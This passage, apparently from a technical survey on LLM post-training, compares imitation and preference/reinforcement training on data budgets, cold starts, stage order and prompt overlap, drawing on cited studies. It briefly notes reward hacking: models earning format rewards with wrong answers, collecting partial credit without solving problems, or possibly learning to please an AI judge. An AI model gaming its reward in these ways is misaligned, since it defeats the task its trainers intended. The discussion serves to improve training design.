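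If a comparison costs $0.001 and a demonstration costs $0.01, a $10 budget buys 1,000 demonstrations for pure imitation. A mixture with 25% demonstrations by count has about 770 demonstrations and 2,300 comparisons. Giving up 230 demonstrations for ten times as many comparisons is a good trade unless comparisons are nearly useless. If a demonstration instead costs $0.001 and a comparison costs $0.005, the same budget buys 10,000 demonstrations for pure imitation, or 625 demonstrations and about 1,900 comparisons for the 25% mixture.

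Wang and colleagues tried cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10 on Llama models, mainly in mathematics, and measured the split in money. They left out the 0% share because it consistently did worse. As demonstrations became more expensive, the near-optimal region (the range of shares within a set tolerance of the best score) generally widened. They found the same pattern in a check on summarization. They infer that teams have more freedom in choosing the split when demonstrations are expensive.

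That freedom may partly reflect measuring the split in money, since a wide range of budget shares can cover a fairly narrow range of example shares. When a demonstration costs 10 times as much as a comparison, spending 25, 50 or 75% of the budget on demonstrations makes them only 3, 9 or 23% of the examples, so three of the four shares tested are comparison-heavy by count. Raising the demonstration share of a $10 budget from 25 to 75% adds 500 demonstrations, compared with 5,000 if demonstrations were as cheap as comparisons.

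The range of near-optimal splits can also be narrow when comparisons cost more than demonstrations. Wang and colleagues reran the mathematics analysis with a budget of GPU time instead of money. An example takes two to three times as long to process in DPO as in imitation training, so they set the cost ratio of demonstrations to comparisons at 0.5. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, only one of the shares tested was then near-optimal, even with a 10% tolerance. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the near-optimal range was 25 percentage points wide. A team with free public demonstrations and expensive expert comparisons might face a similarly narrow range, and should choose its split more carefully than the main results suggest.

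None of these simulations uses a cost ratio above 10. The ratio is 15 in the example with $10 demonstrations, and it would be about 150 if each demonstration cost $100.

### A trial on a small model

Since the best share varies with the task, the model and the prices, Wang and colleagues suggest finding it by experiment on a cheap model:

1. Take the smallest model in the family and train it at imitation shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, each time with the full budget planned for the large model.
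2. Choose a tolerance of 5 to 10% of the small model's best score.
3. Find the lowest and highest shares within that tolerance, and train the large model at the midpoint between them.

For the invented sweep in the previous section, the trial would give a recommended share of 50% with a 5% tolerance and 62.5% with a 10% tolerance. Each is the midpoint of the small model's region, because the large model's region may lie a little higher or lower. A share near the edge of the small model's region could fall outside the large model's, as could the small model's single best share.

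The single best share did in fact carry over unreliably from small models to large ones, especially in the Qwen2.5 family. Wang and colleagues measured how well whole regions carried over with

$$T_\varepsilon=\frac{|\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\text{small})\cap\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\text{large})|}{|\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\text{small})|}$$

which is the fraction of the small model's near-optimal shares that are also near-optimal for the large model. If the small model's region contains 25, 50 and 75% and the large model's contains 50, 75 and 100%, then $T_\varepsilon$ is two-thirds. This fraction rises with the tolerance partly because a wider target is easier to hit. However, when the group used a fixed allowance in points, which usually made the large model's region narrower, regions still carried over better than single best shares in three of four settings.

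The procedure was applied to the group's existing runs on all four tasks, which used Llama and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The share it picked met the tolerance on the larger model in 94.3% of cases when the tolerance was 5%, and in 97.1% when it was 10%.

These success rates need to be compared with the rate from always choosing 50%. Wang and colleagues report that baseline only for the three cases covered in the previous section, which involve helpfulness and instruction following. With a 5% tolerance, a fixed 50% succeeded at most 60% of the time in those cases, while shares taken from the small model succeeded 90 to 95% of the time. With a 10% tolerance, the fixed share succeeded 70 to 100% of the time, and the small model's shares 95 to 100%. The trial is therefore clearly worth running at the stricter tolerance, at least for those two tasks, but a fixed 50% is often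 good enough at the looser one. There is no such comparison for mathematics or summarization, or against a fixed 25%, which the earlier evidence makes the more natural default for a budget of several thousand examples.

### The data the trial needs

The computing time for the trial costs almost nothing. Wang and colleagues estimate that five runs on a 1-billion-parameter model, with 10,000 examples per run, take about 100 GPU-minutes in total and cost $2.10, the same as one run on an 8-billion-parameter model.

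The data for these runs cost more than the budget itself. The run at 100% needs the whole budget's worth of demonstrations, and the run at 0% needs the whole budget's worth of comparisons. For the $10,000 budget above, that means 10,000 demonstrations and about 14,930 comparisons, which together cost $20,000. Dropping the 0% and 100% runs lowers the total to $15,000. A team that already owned all this data could train on all of it instead of choosing a split.

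Wang and colleagues didn't face this problem because they used public datasets, and they note that their budget excludes the cost of the search. The trial makes most sense for a team that already has similar data or repeatedly buys data for the same task. A team could also run it on cheap machine-generated data before paying people, but it would have to assume that the best split is the same for machine-generated and human data. The success rates don't cover that case, since the small and large models trained on data from the same sources.

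Shrinking the trial to a fifth of the budget means a 25% money share buys 500 demonstrations and about 2,240 comparisons. With well under 5,000 examples in total, scores are noisy and the best share may differ from the one for the full budget.

### When a small model gives the wrong answer

The trial also relies on small and large models benefiting from the same kind of data. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) found a case where they apparently didn't. Li trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with several methods and tested them on GSM8K. The demonstrations were the dataset's own solutions, and the comparisons came from model-written answers. One method was SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and averages an answer's log-probability over its tokens.

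| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Imitation | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

A team that looked only at the small model would spend its budget on demonstrations. On the large model, imitation added less than a point, while DPO added eight. Li advises testing methods at the model size a team plans to use, because rankings at 3 billion parameters or below didn't predict the ranking at 7 billion.

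Much of the reversal seems to come from formatting, since an answer is scored as correct only if it is in the expected format. Under more lenient marking, which accepts the right number anywhere in the answer, imitation at 7 billion parameters rises to about 80.3% and SimPO falls to about 80.9%, nearly closing a gap of more than nine points. The large model may also have learned little from its demonstrations because the learning rate was low. Li used the same rate for every method, a tenth of what Wang and colleagues used for imitation and a fiftieth of what Raghavendra and colleagues used.

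Li also compared methods on models that had already been instruction-trained, and did not divide a budget between two stages. The result doesn't refute the small-model trial, which worked well on the same model family. But it is a good reason to test the recommended share against at least one alternative on the large model before buying the rest of the data, and to score the answers in more than one way.

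### Buying in instalments

This is advice, not an experimental finding. A team that can't afford the full trial can buy its data in stages and use the results of each stage to plan the next. With $10,000 and the prices above, it might first spend $2,000 on 2,000 demonstrations and train on them. The resulting model can then write the answers for another $2,000 of comparisons, about 2,985 of them, which keeps those comparisons on-policy.

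The team then trains three versions of the model it plans to use: one on all the data, one without $1,000 of the demonstrations, and one without $1,000 of the comparisons. Because both cuts are worth the same amount, the larger drop in score shows which kind of data improves the model more per dollar. The team spends the next $2,000 on that kind and repeats the test. After the first $4,000, either kind's final share of the budget can still be anywhere from 20 to 80%.

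The differences will often be small, so each version needs several runs with different random seeds. If the drops still look alike, the team can buy whichever data are easier to get. If unsure, it should buy demonstrations early, because adding them later means repeating the imitation stage, which leaves the comparisons already bought with answers from an outdated model. If demonstrations cost $10 each, a $2,000 instalment buys only 200, and the effect of removing half of them may be hard to distinguish from noise, so the first instalment should be larger.

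Commercial suppliers already work in a similar way. According to Lambert, they typically deliver human comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers often discard much of the early data because its quality is poor. But he estimates that even a smaller contract costs around $500,000, so a team with $10,000 will probably have to recruit its own annotators or use a crowdsourcing platform. Larger buyers have to book mathematics and coding annotators weeks ahead, and should agree with the supplier before work starts that they can move annotators from writing answers to judging them.

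## Which stage comes first, and whether either can be skipped

Buying demonstrations early makes sense if the imitation stage comes first, as it does in nearly every pipeline described so far. A team could also skip that stage, stop after it, reverse the order, or alternate between imitation and reinforcement. The best choice depends largely on what the starting model can already do. Imitation matters most for a base model, which has only been pretrained and may rarely write the kind of answer the team wants. Many teams instead start with a model already trained to follow instructions, and another round of imitation sometimes does harm.

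### Why DPO struggles on a base model

Preference and reinforcement training can fail when the starting model rarely produces the desired kind of answer. Researchers call this failure a cold start, and it happens differently in DPO and GRPO.

Suppose a team wants mathematics solutions in numbered steps, but its base model uses that layout in only one of every 1,000 answers. Each preference comparison contains two solutions in numbered steps, one right and one wrong. Among numbered solutions, the model assigns the right one a probability of 0.010 and the wrong one 0.020. Among all answers, their probabilities are 0.00001 and 0.00002.

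DPO training then raises the first figure to 0.020 and lowers the second to 0.010. With $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626, as it did for the two poems in the first section, because the factor of 0.001 applies to both solutions and cancels. The model is now more likely to write the right numbered solution than the wrong one, but it may still write numbered solutions only once in 1,000 answers. The loss would be the same if the model now used the layout in every answer, or ten times less often than before. Nothing cancels in the imitation loss, so it would fall by 6.9 on every demonstration if the model always used the layout.

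The reference model is a second obstacle, because here it is the base model, which rarely uses the layout. The larger $\beta$ is, the higher the reward an answer this rare needs to become common.

Unlike this example, real comparisons sometimes pair a well-formatted solution with a badly formatted one, so DPO can also teach a model something about layout.

### What 1,000 demonstrations changed

Raghavendra and colleagues tested how few demonstrations are enough to avoid a cold start. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples, of which 1,000, 100 or none were demonstrations for imitation. The rest were comparisons, which they used to train the model with either DPO or KTO. A small imitation stage greatly improved performance in mathematics with both methods, and the team reports a gain of 15 to 20% on GSM8K. Instruction following improved more gradually as the share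 of demonstrations rose.

They also checked 50 answers to GSM8K questions by hand, noting whether each was correct, showed any working, and followed the exact format. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, although its instructions asked for numbered steps. After DPO on 10,000 comparisons, more answers showed some working, but they still didn't follow the format and accuracy hardly improved. When 1,000 demonstrations replaced 1,000 of the comparisons, the model used the format and got many more answers right. A sample of 50 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points for rates near 50%, so this check is better evidence about the large change in format than about small changes in accuracy.

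One of the questions asks for the price of a pair of boots, and the right answer is $104. The base model answered $200 with no working. After training on 1,000 demonstrations alone, the model wrote four neat steps but got $94 because it subtracted $5 instead of adding it. After training on 10,000 comparisons alone, it numbered its lines and then repeated the same meaningless sum over and over. After training on both kinds of data, it reached $104 in the right format.

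The average lengths fit this example. Answers from the model trained only on comparisons averaged 568 characters, compared with 446 for the model trained on both and 457 for the training data. The base model's answers averaged 289.

The team ran DPO directly on the base model with a lower $\beta$, which loosens the constraint to stay close to the reference model. Using 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, mathematics scores rose only slightly, so the constraint seems to be a small part of the problem. Loosening it lets the layout become more common, but if both answers in most pairs already have that layout, the loss does little to encourage it.

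Model size mattered more. Without demonstrations, DPO did little or nothing for the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models on any of the four tasks. As the number of comparisons grew, the 8-billion-parameter model eventually improved at summarization and instruction following, but its improvement in mathematics stayed modest.

The design may exaggerate the benefit of imitation in mathematics. The answers in the mathematics comparisons came from a Llama model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so they are nearly on-policy for a model that has just been trained on 1,000 demonstrations but far off-policy for the base model. The experiment therefore changes both whether the model has had imitation training and how closely the preference data match its own outputs.

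### When every attempt fails

In GRPO, a group of answers with equal scores contributes nothing, so pass-or-fail scoring works only on mixed groups of successes and failures. If the model succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$ and writes $G$ answers, the chance of a mixed group is

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

| Success rate on the prompt | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
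| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |

Larger groups help when successes are rare, but they require generating many more answers, and no group size helps when the success rate is zero.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about one practitioner's runs on a few GPUs, describes a first attempt in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model. Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to turn written descriptions of planning problems into code for an optimization program. The model solved none of the job-scheduling problems at the start, so they didn't try reinforcement on those problems. Imitation alone raised its score to 96% on 50 test problems.

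Frequent zero rewards don't always mean a cold start, however. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because the reward was zero in about 70% of steps. In the other steps the average reward was 0.48, and the model was learning from them. Another of Verma's runs failed because a 256-token limit cut off every answer before the end. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of answers were cut off, and the reward eventually reached 2.96 out of roughly 3 without any demonstrations.

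Some teams try to overcome a cold start by adding a small reward for the right format. Verma warns that a model can earn all of this reward while getting every answer wrong, and recommends rewarding format only when the answer is correct. That stops the model from earning reward for wrong answers but brings back the original problem, because the answers in a group all get the same score when none is correct.

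Easier prompts are a better remedy where they exist. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small reasoning model from Zyphra that was trained partly on 400 puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty. Zyphra started each generator at a level where the model succeeded about half the time, then made it easier when a whole group failed and harder when more than 70% of a group succeeded. This works for puzzles, but most real tasks don't have adjustable difficulty.

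### Base models that went straight to reinforcement

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known model trained without an imitation stage. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that applying GRPO directly to its large base model had raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The base model already solved about one problem in six, so GRPO had some correct answers to reinforce. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for wider use, the company added an imitation stage with thousands of long worked answers before reinforcement learning, largely to make the model's answers readable.

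Much smaller base models can now skip imitation for some skills. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Its score on the 2026 AIME rose from 6.5 to 25.8%, and in a separate run its IFEval score rose from 46.0 to 86.2%. For two skills that involve calling software tools, web search and customer service for an online shop, the researchers first trained the model to imitate successful attempts. Both skills require precisely structured commands that the base model hadn't learned, and it completed only 3.5% of the shop tasks. The researchers didn't test these skills without the imitation stage, so its necessity is a reasonable but untested assumption.

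A base model in 2026 may also have been trained on a great deal of material that used to belong to the imitation stage. ZAYA1's developers put long reasoning examples into every phase of pretraining, and such examples made up 86% of a later phase of 1.2 trillion tokens. A team that skips imitation after that kind of pretraining is partly relying on imitation done earlier, which another organization paid for if the team downloaded the model.

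### Starting from an instruction-trained model

Three groups compared imitation and reinforcement on models that had already had instruction training. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) trained two models to judge how natural an answer would sound to native speakers of 47 language varieties. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which accepts images as well as text, to reason about pictures. In the study of planning problems, Gao and colleagues used both methods on a task the model could sometimes solve: dividing limited resources between activities.

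| Task and model | Before | Imitation only | Reinforcement only | Imitation, then reinforcement | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers, Qwen3 4B | 57.1 | 53.7 | 60.0 | 58.8 | – |
| Judging answers, Llama 4 Scout | 56.3 | 60.1 | 62.6 | 61.1 | – |
| Reasoning about images, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50.3 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 51.4 | 53.6 |
| Resource allocation, Qwen2.5 7B | 13.3 | 51.2 | 44.0 | 35.5 at best | – |

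All scores are percentages. The first two rows give accuracy in predicting which of two answers human raters scored higher, or whether the answers tied. The third row is an average over five tests, and the last is the share of 248 problems solved. The usual order, imitation and then reinforcement, doesn't score highest in any row, though the reasons differ between rows.

In MENLO, the demonstrations contained human grades without any reasoning, but the reinforcement stage rewarded models for reasoning before grading. After imitation, the models tended to copy placeholder text from the prompt where their reasoning should go. Imitation even made Qwen3, which reasons by default, worse than before. Starting reinforcement from the imitation-trained model lowered accuracy by 1.2 and 1.5 points compared with skipping imitation. With about 1,770 test pairs, a single score has a standard error of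 about 1.2 points, so the safe conclusion is that imitation didn't help. Whitehouse and colleagues advise starting directly with reinforcement when a task needs reasoning and the demonstrations don't contain any.

The demonstrations for the image task did contain reasoning, but the result was no better. Chen and colleagues had 34,000 questions, each with a long worked answer from a version of the same model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1. Imitating these answers raised the average by about a point, while GRPO without imitation raised it by nearly five. Running GRPO after imitation left the average at 51.4. Cutting the imitation stage from four passes through the data to one didn't solve the problem. Imitation did slightly better than reinforcement on MathVision, the hardest test (29.7% against 29.0%), but it made answers more than ten times as long and hurt accuracy on easy questions.

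The image result is stronger evidence against this set of demonstrations than against imitation in general. Training on 1,000 text-only demonstrations written by DeepSeek-R1 raised the average to 52.5, more than the 34,000 image examples did, but Chen and colleagues didn't report applying reinforcement learning to the resulting model. Training on 1,000 demonstrations from a Gemini model for the same questions lowered the average to 48.7.

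Training on imitation alone worked best for resource allocation, where most of the difficulty lies in copying numbers. A problem may contain dozens of prices, limits and quantities, and one wrong figure makes the solution wrong. Imitation corrects the model at the token where it miscopies a number, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives the same zero to an answer with one wrong figure as to one with the wrong method. Gao and colleagues tried giving partial credit for code that ran and met some of the constraints, but the score fell to 30.2%, apparently because the model learned to collect partial credit without fully solving the problem.

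Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained a model by imitation on the easiest problems, which had up to two quantities to choose, then continued on harder ones with either imitation or GRPO. The two methods performed about equally up to five quantities. At ten, imitation scored 37.5% and GRPO 28.6%.

The 35.5% result for imitation followed by reinforcement isn't a fair test of that order. Gao and colleagues started GRPO from eight checkpoints of an imitation run that never got above 37.9%, far below the 51.2% of their main imitation run. GRPO slightly improved three of the eight checkpoints and lowered the weakest from 7.7% accuracy to zero. They don't report results for GRPO started from the 51.2% model, which is the one a team would use.

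### Reversing or alternating the stages

Chen and colleagues also tried alternating the two methods. In their interleaved run, the model imitated a worked answer only when all its own attempts at a question had failed, and learned from the other questions by GRPO. This run scored 53.6, higher than running the stages one after the other but lower than reinforcement learning alone. Imitating on every question was worse, because the imitation loss dominated and the rewards grew more slowly or fell.

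A gentler version first showed the model full worked answers to the questions it couldn't solve, then only the opening passages, and finally none of the answer. The model imitated the part it was shown and learned by reinforcement from the part it wrote. This run scored 54.9, about the same as reinforcement alone at 55.1, so adding imitation didn't raise the score in this experiment. The run scored 0.8 points higher on MathVision and about a point lower on another mathematics test, so the demonstrations mostly changed which questions the model got right.

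One run in the same study comes close to reversing the order. Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question from the reinforcement-trained model and kept the 230,000 correct ones. They added long worked answers for the questions it never solved, then trained by imitation on the combined set. The average was 54.0, about a point below the reinforcement-trained model's. On one test, answers became ten times as long and accuracy dropped by 3.8 points. Because most of the demonstrations were the model's own work, ordinary demonstrations from people or other models could well change the model more.

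One argument for putting imitation first is that it changes the model broadly, which can undo the finer adjustments of reinforcement if it comes last. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation as shifting a model's token probabilities broadly and reinforcement as adjusting them selectively. In the ACLArena experiments, imitation typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement did.

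### Longer sequences

Real pipelines often have more than two stages, and developers usually choose the order by judgement. Zyphra's model was trained by imitation on 660 billion tokens and then went through four reinforcement stages: 232 steps of mathematics and puzzles, 400 steps on the adjustable puzzles, 848 steps of mathematics and code, and 384 steps on chat and instruction following. Washbourne and colleagues put chat last because they wanted to build up abilities with reliable automatic scoring before using a reward model's scores. Their reasoning is sensible, but it isn't experimental evidence for this order. Their headline mathematics scores come from before the chat stage, so they don't show whether that stage reduced the model's accuracy.

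ACLArena also fixed its training sequence in advance, starting with mathematics, then search, shop tasks and instruction following. But it measured every skill after every stage and trained separate models from the base model on one skill each, so readers can check whether the earlier stages helped with the later ones.

| Model after | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Search (Natural Questions) | Shop tasks (τ³ retail) | Instructions (IFEval) |
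|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Shop tasks | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| One skill only | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |

Before the model had any search training, mathematics training raised its search score from 13.3 to 22.0. But after search training, the model that started with mathematics reached only 45.2, while the one trained on search alone reached 49.9. Earlier stages changed scores on shop tasks and instruction following by less than two points. In this sequence, earlier training did little for the skills trained later, and the larger effect was on which skills the model retained at the end.

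The table doesn't show whether imitation caused the collapse in mathematics during the shop stage. Both the shop and search stages began with demonstrations, yet mathematics fell by only 2.5 points during the search stage. Each stage also included reinforcement on a new task, so the effects of imitation and reinforcement can't be separated. The researchers did not try another order, such as putting mathematics last.

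### Signs that a model needs an imitation stage

A team can test for a cold start before buying much data. It needs perhaps 200 prompts from the intended task and a way to grade answers. The team has the model write eight answers to each prompt, using the instructions, length limit and sampling settings planned for training, and measures two things.

The success rate over several samples matters most for GRPO. The share of prompts with both successes and failures is more useful than the average, which can hide a mixture of prompts the model always solves and prompts it never solves. One failed group is weak evidence that the model can't solve a prompt, because a model with a 10% success rate fails all eight attempts 43% of the time. If nearly all 200 groups fail, the team should first read some answers to check that they aren't cut off and that the marking program can find the result. If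 the failures are real, the team needs demonstrations or easier prompts.

For DPO, the share of answers in the right format is the more important measure. If it is low, the model needs demonstrations, and in the Llama experiment 1,000 were enough to teach the layout of a mathematics solution. Marking correctness separately from format helps identify which kind of demonstration is needed. If the model gets the right result in the wrong layout, it needs only demonstrations of the layout, which people can write without being experts in the subject. Demonstrations of how to solve the problem are harder to write, and they are needed when the model uses the layout perfectly but never gets the right result.

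If both measures look good, as they often will with an instruction-trained model, the team can try starting with preference or reinforcement training. It should still compare one such run with one that first uses a tenth of the budget for imitation. For tasks that depend on exact copying, it should also try imitation alone. Before any of these runs, the team should check that its demonstrations contain everything the next stage will reward, including the reasoning if the model is supposed to reason.

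## Using the same prompts in both stages or keeping them apart

A team can reuse the prompts from its first-stage demonstrations in the second stage. Prompt overlap is the fraction of second-stage prompts that the model already trained on in the first stage. High overlap saves the work of finding new prompts, but the model may have little left to learn from the old ones.

The poem about ten chemical elements from the first section shows four ways to reuse material:

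| What the team reuses | Example |
|---|---|
| A prompt, with new answers | The model imitates a poem, then writes two more for the same prompt, and an annotator picks one |
| A preferred answer | The winning poem in a comparison also serves as a demonstration |
| A prompt, in several comparisons | An annotator ranks four poems, and the team trains on all six possible pairs |
| A reward model's prompt | A reward model trains on poems for this prompt, then scores new ones for it during reinforcement |

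The evidence is best for the first of these, especially when the second stage is GRPO.

### Lean statements at three levels of overlap

In *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*, Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026) varied how much the prompts in the two stages overlapped. They trained Qwen3-8B to translate mathematics problems into Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The model had to state each problem as a theorem but did not have to prove it.

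The model first imitated 20,000 demonstrations from four public datasets. Three separate GRPO runs then started from this imitation-trained model and used the same settings, with about 16,000 prompts per run and eight generated answers per prompt. In one run, none of the prompts had appeared among the demonstrations. In another 30% had, and in the third all of them had.

Statements that Lean rejected scored zero. Google's Gemini Flash 3 compared the others with the dataset's own versions and scored them from 0 to 1. Lean's check alone would have been a poor reward, because a statement can be valid code and still misstate the problem. For example, one problem asks how many regions $n$ great circles in general position make on a sphere, and the answer is $n^2-n+2$. A model wrote a theorem that $n^2-n+2$ equals itself, which Lean accepted and Gemini scored at zero.

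The tests were 495 problems from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination, and 672 from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates. In the table, an answer counts as faithful if Lean accepts it and Gemini scores it at 0.7 or more. All figures are percentages for a single attempt.

| Training | Gaokao, faithful | Gaokao, accepted by Lean | Putnam, faithful | Putnam, accepted by Lean |
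|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 19.9 | 3.3 | 11.3 |
| Imitation only | 41.0 | 61.8 | 14.3 | 28.5 |
| GRPO only | 28.1 | 50.9 | 11.9 | 36.1 |
| Both, 0% overlap | 51.4 | 77.6 | 23.6 | 47.9 |
| Both, 30% overlap | 48.6 | 76.4 | 22.9 | 46.4 |
| Both, 100% overlap | 40.6 | 62.9 | 14.7 | 29.1 |

GRPO added 10.4 points on the Gaokao problems and 9.3 on the Putnam problems with fresh prompts, but changed both scores by less than half a point with reused ones. Gemini was the judge in both training and testing, so the model could have learned to produce whatever Gemini scores highly. But the share of statements that Lean accepted, which doesn't depend on Gemini, followed the same pattern.

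At 30% overlap, about 11,200 of the 16,000 prompts (70%) were new, and the run kept 73% of the full gain on the Gaokao and 92% on the Putnam. This is roughly what one would expect if the reused prompts had no effect. A team that discovers some accidental overlap has probably wasted computing time without harming its model.

Su and colleagues ran each condition only once. They describe accuracy as falling steadily with overlap, but the difference between 0 and 30% overlap could be due to chance, since the standard error on the Gaokao test could be as large as 2.2 points. The ten-point difference between 0 and 100% is too large to be explained by that error, but it could still come from one unlucky training run. Repeating the experiment with two or three seeds would be more useful than testing more levels of overlap.

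### When every answer gets the same score

The usual explanation for such a result is that the model already succeeds on the prompts it has imitated. With pass-or-fail marks, the model learns nothing from a GRPO group whose answers all get the same mark. This happens just as often on prompts the model almost always solves as on those it almost never solves, for which we calculated the rate in the previous section. At a 90% success rate, all eight answers in a group are right $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of the time.

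| Success rate on the prompt | Groups of 8 that all agree | Groups of 64 that all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |

Imitation raises the success rate most on the prompts it uses, so reusing them in preference learning moves training towards the high success rates at the bottom of the table. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues keep drawing prompts until they have filled each batch with groups of answers that have mixed scores. But at a 99% success rate, a model would have to answer about 13 prompts, eight times each, to produce one such group.

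Su and colleagues suggest that their reused prompts no longer gave a reward signal to learn from in this way, but the calculation doesn't fully apply to their experiment because the scores were graded. Eight good statements might receive 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0, which leaves some differences to learn from. The scores would be equal if the model had memorized the demonstration and wrote the same statement every time.

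Su and colleagues also list reward normalization as off. This may mean only that they didn't divide by the standard deviation. If they didn't subtract the group's average either, training would make all eight answers more likely even when their scores were equal, so GRPO would mostly reinforce what the model already wrote.

The training records give mixed support to Su and colleagues' explanation. Runs with more overlap produced less varied answers, as expected if the model was repeating what it had memorized. But if familiar prompts raise the reward, the 100% run should have had the highest average reward during training, and the 30% run did instead. The researchers didn't test the explanation directly, for example by repeating the full-overlap run on only the prompts the model still got wrong.

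They also offer a simpler explanation, which is that variety generally helps, and the model saw about 36,000 different problems over the two stages with no overlap, compared with 20,000 with full overlap. That could easily explain why fresh prompts did better, but it is less convincing as a reason why GRPO on 16,000 old problems brought no improvement despite the new kind of feedback.

### Full overlap without the failure

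Other models have also improved when both stages used the same prompts. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about methods that merge the two stages, used the same 46,000 mathematics prompts for imitation and for GRPO. The demonstrations were worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-Math 7B averaged 52.2 on six mathematics tests after imitation and 57.0 after GRPO. These scores are averages over three independent runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3, so the gain is much larger than the variation between runs.

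The model trained on each solution to these prompts three times during imitation. The 500 GRPO steps, with 128 prompts each, then covered the whole set about 1.4 times.

Qwen's success rate at the start of GRPO may explain why it could still learn. Its average training reward began above 80%. If the rate were 80% on every prompt, five groups in six would still contain both right and wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B began at about 60%, so it had more room to improve. On the five tests that both models took, GRPO added 9.8 points for Llama and 5.4 for Qwen.

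These averages could still hide prompts that the model always or never solves, so a team needs the success rate for each prompt.

The demonstrations also differed. The DeepSeek-R1 solutions in this dataset average 4,200 tokens, and the automatic checker tests only the final answer. A model can imitate the style of such a solution and still make a mistake along the way. Lean statements are much shorter, and Gemini compared the model's version with the same statement the model had already imitated. The first stage had therefore taught nearly everything the second stage rewarded for reused Lean prompts, but not for mathematics with long solutions. This seems the most likely reason for the different results, although neither group tested it.

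The GRPO stages also differed. Limozin and colleagues generated about 512,000 answers, four times as many as Su and colleagues, and dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference model. But the Lean model improved a great deal on fresh prompts despite shorter training and the penalty, so these settings can't be the whole explanation.

Limozin and colleagues' result shows that GRPO can be useful without new prompts. It does not show that reused prompts are as good as fresh ones, because they had no run with fresh prompts, which might have taken the model past 57.0.

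Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) also tested full overlap in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model, trained it to imitate one worked solution per mathematics question, and then applied GRPO to the same questions. On GSM8K, first-attempt accuracy kept rising during GRPO, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell. Both measures rose when they applied GRPO to the pretrained model without imitation.

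Bansal and colleagues conclude that imitation narrows the range of solutions a model will try. They had no run that used one set of questions for imitation and another for GRPO, so reusing questions could be part of the cause. The Lean results are weak evidence that the choice of prompts also affects this range. GRPO on fresh prompts raised the share of Putnam problems with at least one faithful answer in eight attempts from 34.2% to 43.0%, compared with 34.8% after GRPO on reused prompts.

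The loss of variety in the model's answers may not matter for a chatbot that gives one answer, but it matters more when a system generates many answers and keeps those that pass a check, as a Lean user might do with proofs.

### Comparisons on prompts the model has imitated

DPO can't lose its training signal in the same way, because its loss starts at the same value on every pair. A prompt the model has already seen still produces an update, although the update may be less useful.

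In 2024, while preparing preference data for Llama 3.1 models, the Allen Institute for AI compared 100,000 prompts already used in imitation training with unused prompts from the same public datasets. The imitation-trained model and other models answered the prompts, and GPT-4o rated the answers. After DPO, the model trained on the unused prompts had a slightly higher average score.

The institute found no such advantage with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Adding only the WildChat prompts already used in the imitation stage gave a better average than adding both those and the unused ones. The best mixtures overall combined reused and new prompts. In the final set for the 8-billion-parameter model, at least 133,562 of the 271,409 comparisons, or 49%, had prompts from the imitation stage.

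Olmo 3 continued this practice. Ettinger and colleagues took about five-sixths of the reasoning model's preference prompts from the non-reasoning model's demonstration set. That set shares several sources with the reasoning model's own demonstrations, so the large gains in programming and mathematics described in the first section came from prompts that partly overlapped with those demonstrations, though the answers were new.

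Raghavendra and colleagues never used a prompt in both stages, because reuse had led to "diminishing performance" in early experiments. They give no figures for this effect. In their budget results, 10,000 examples therefore always meant 10,000 prompts divided between the stages. The best share of imitation data could be different for a team that reuses its demonstration prompts for comparisons.

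The DPO results suggest that reusing prompts from the imitation stage does little harm, if any. A team with no new prompts can reuse old ones for preference comparisons with less worry than for GRPO, as long as the answers are new.

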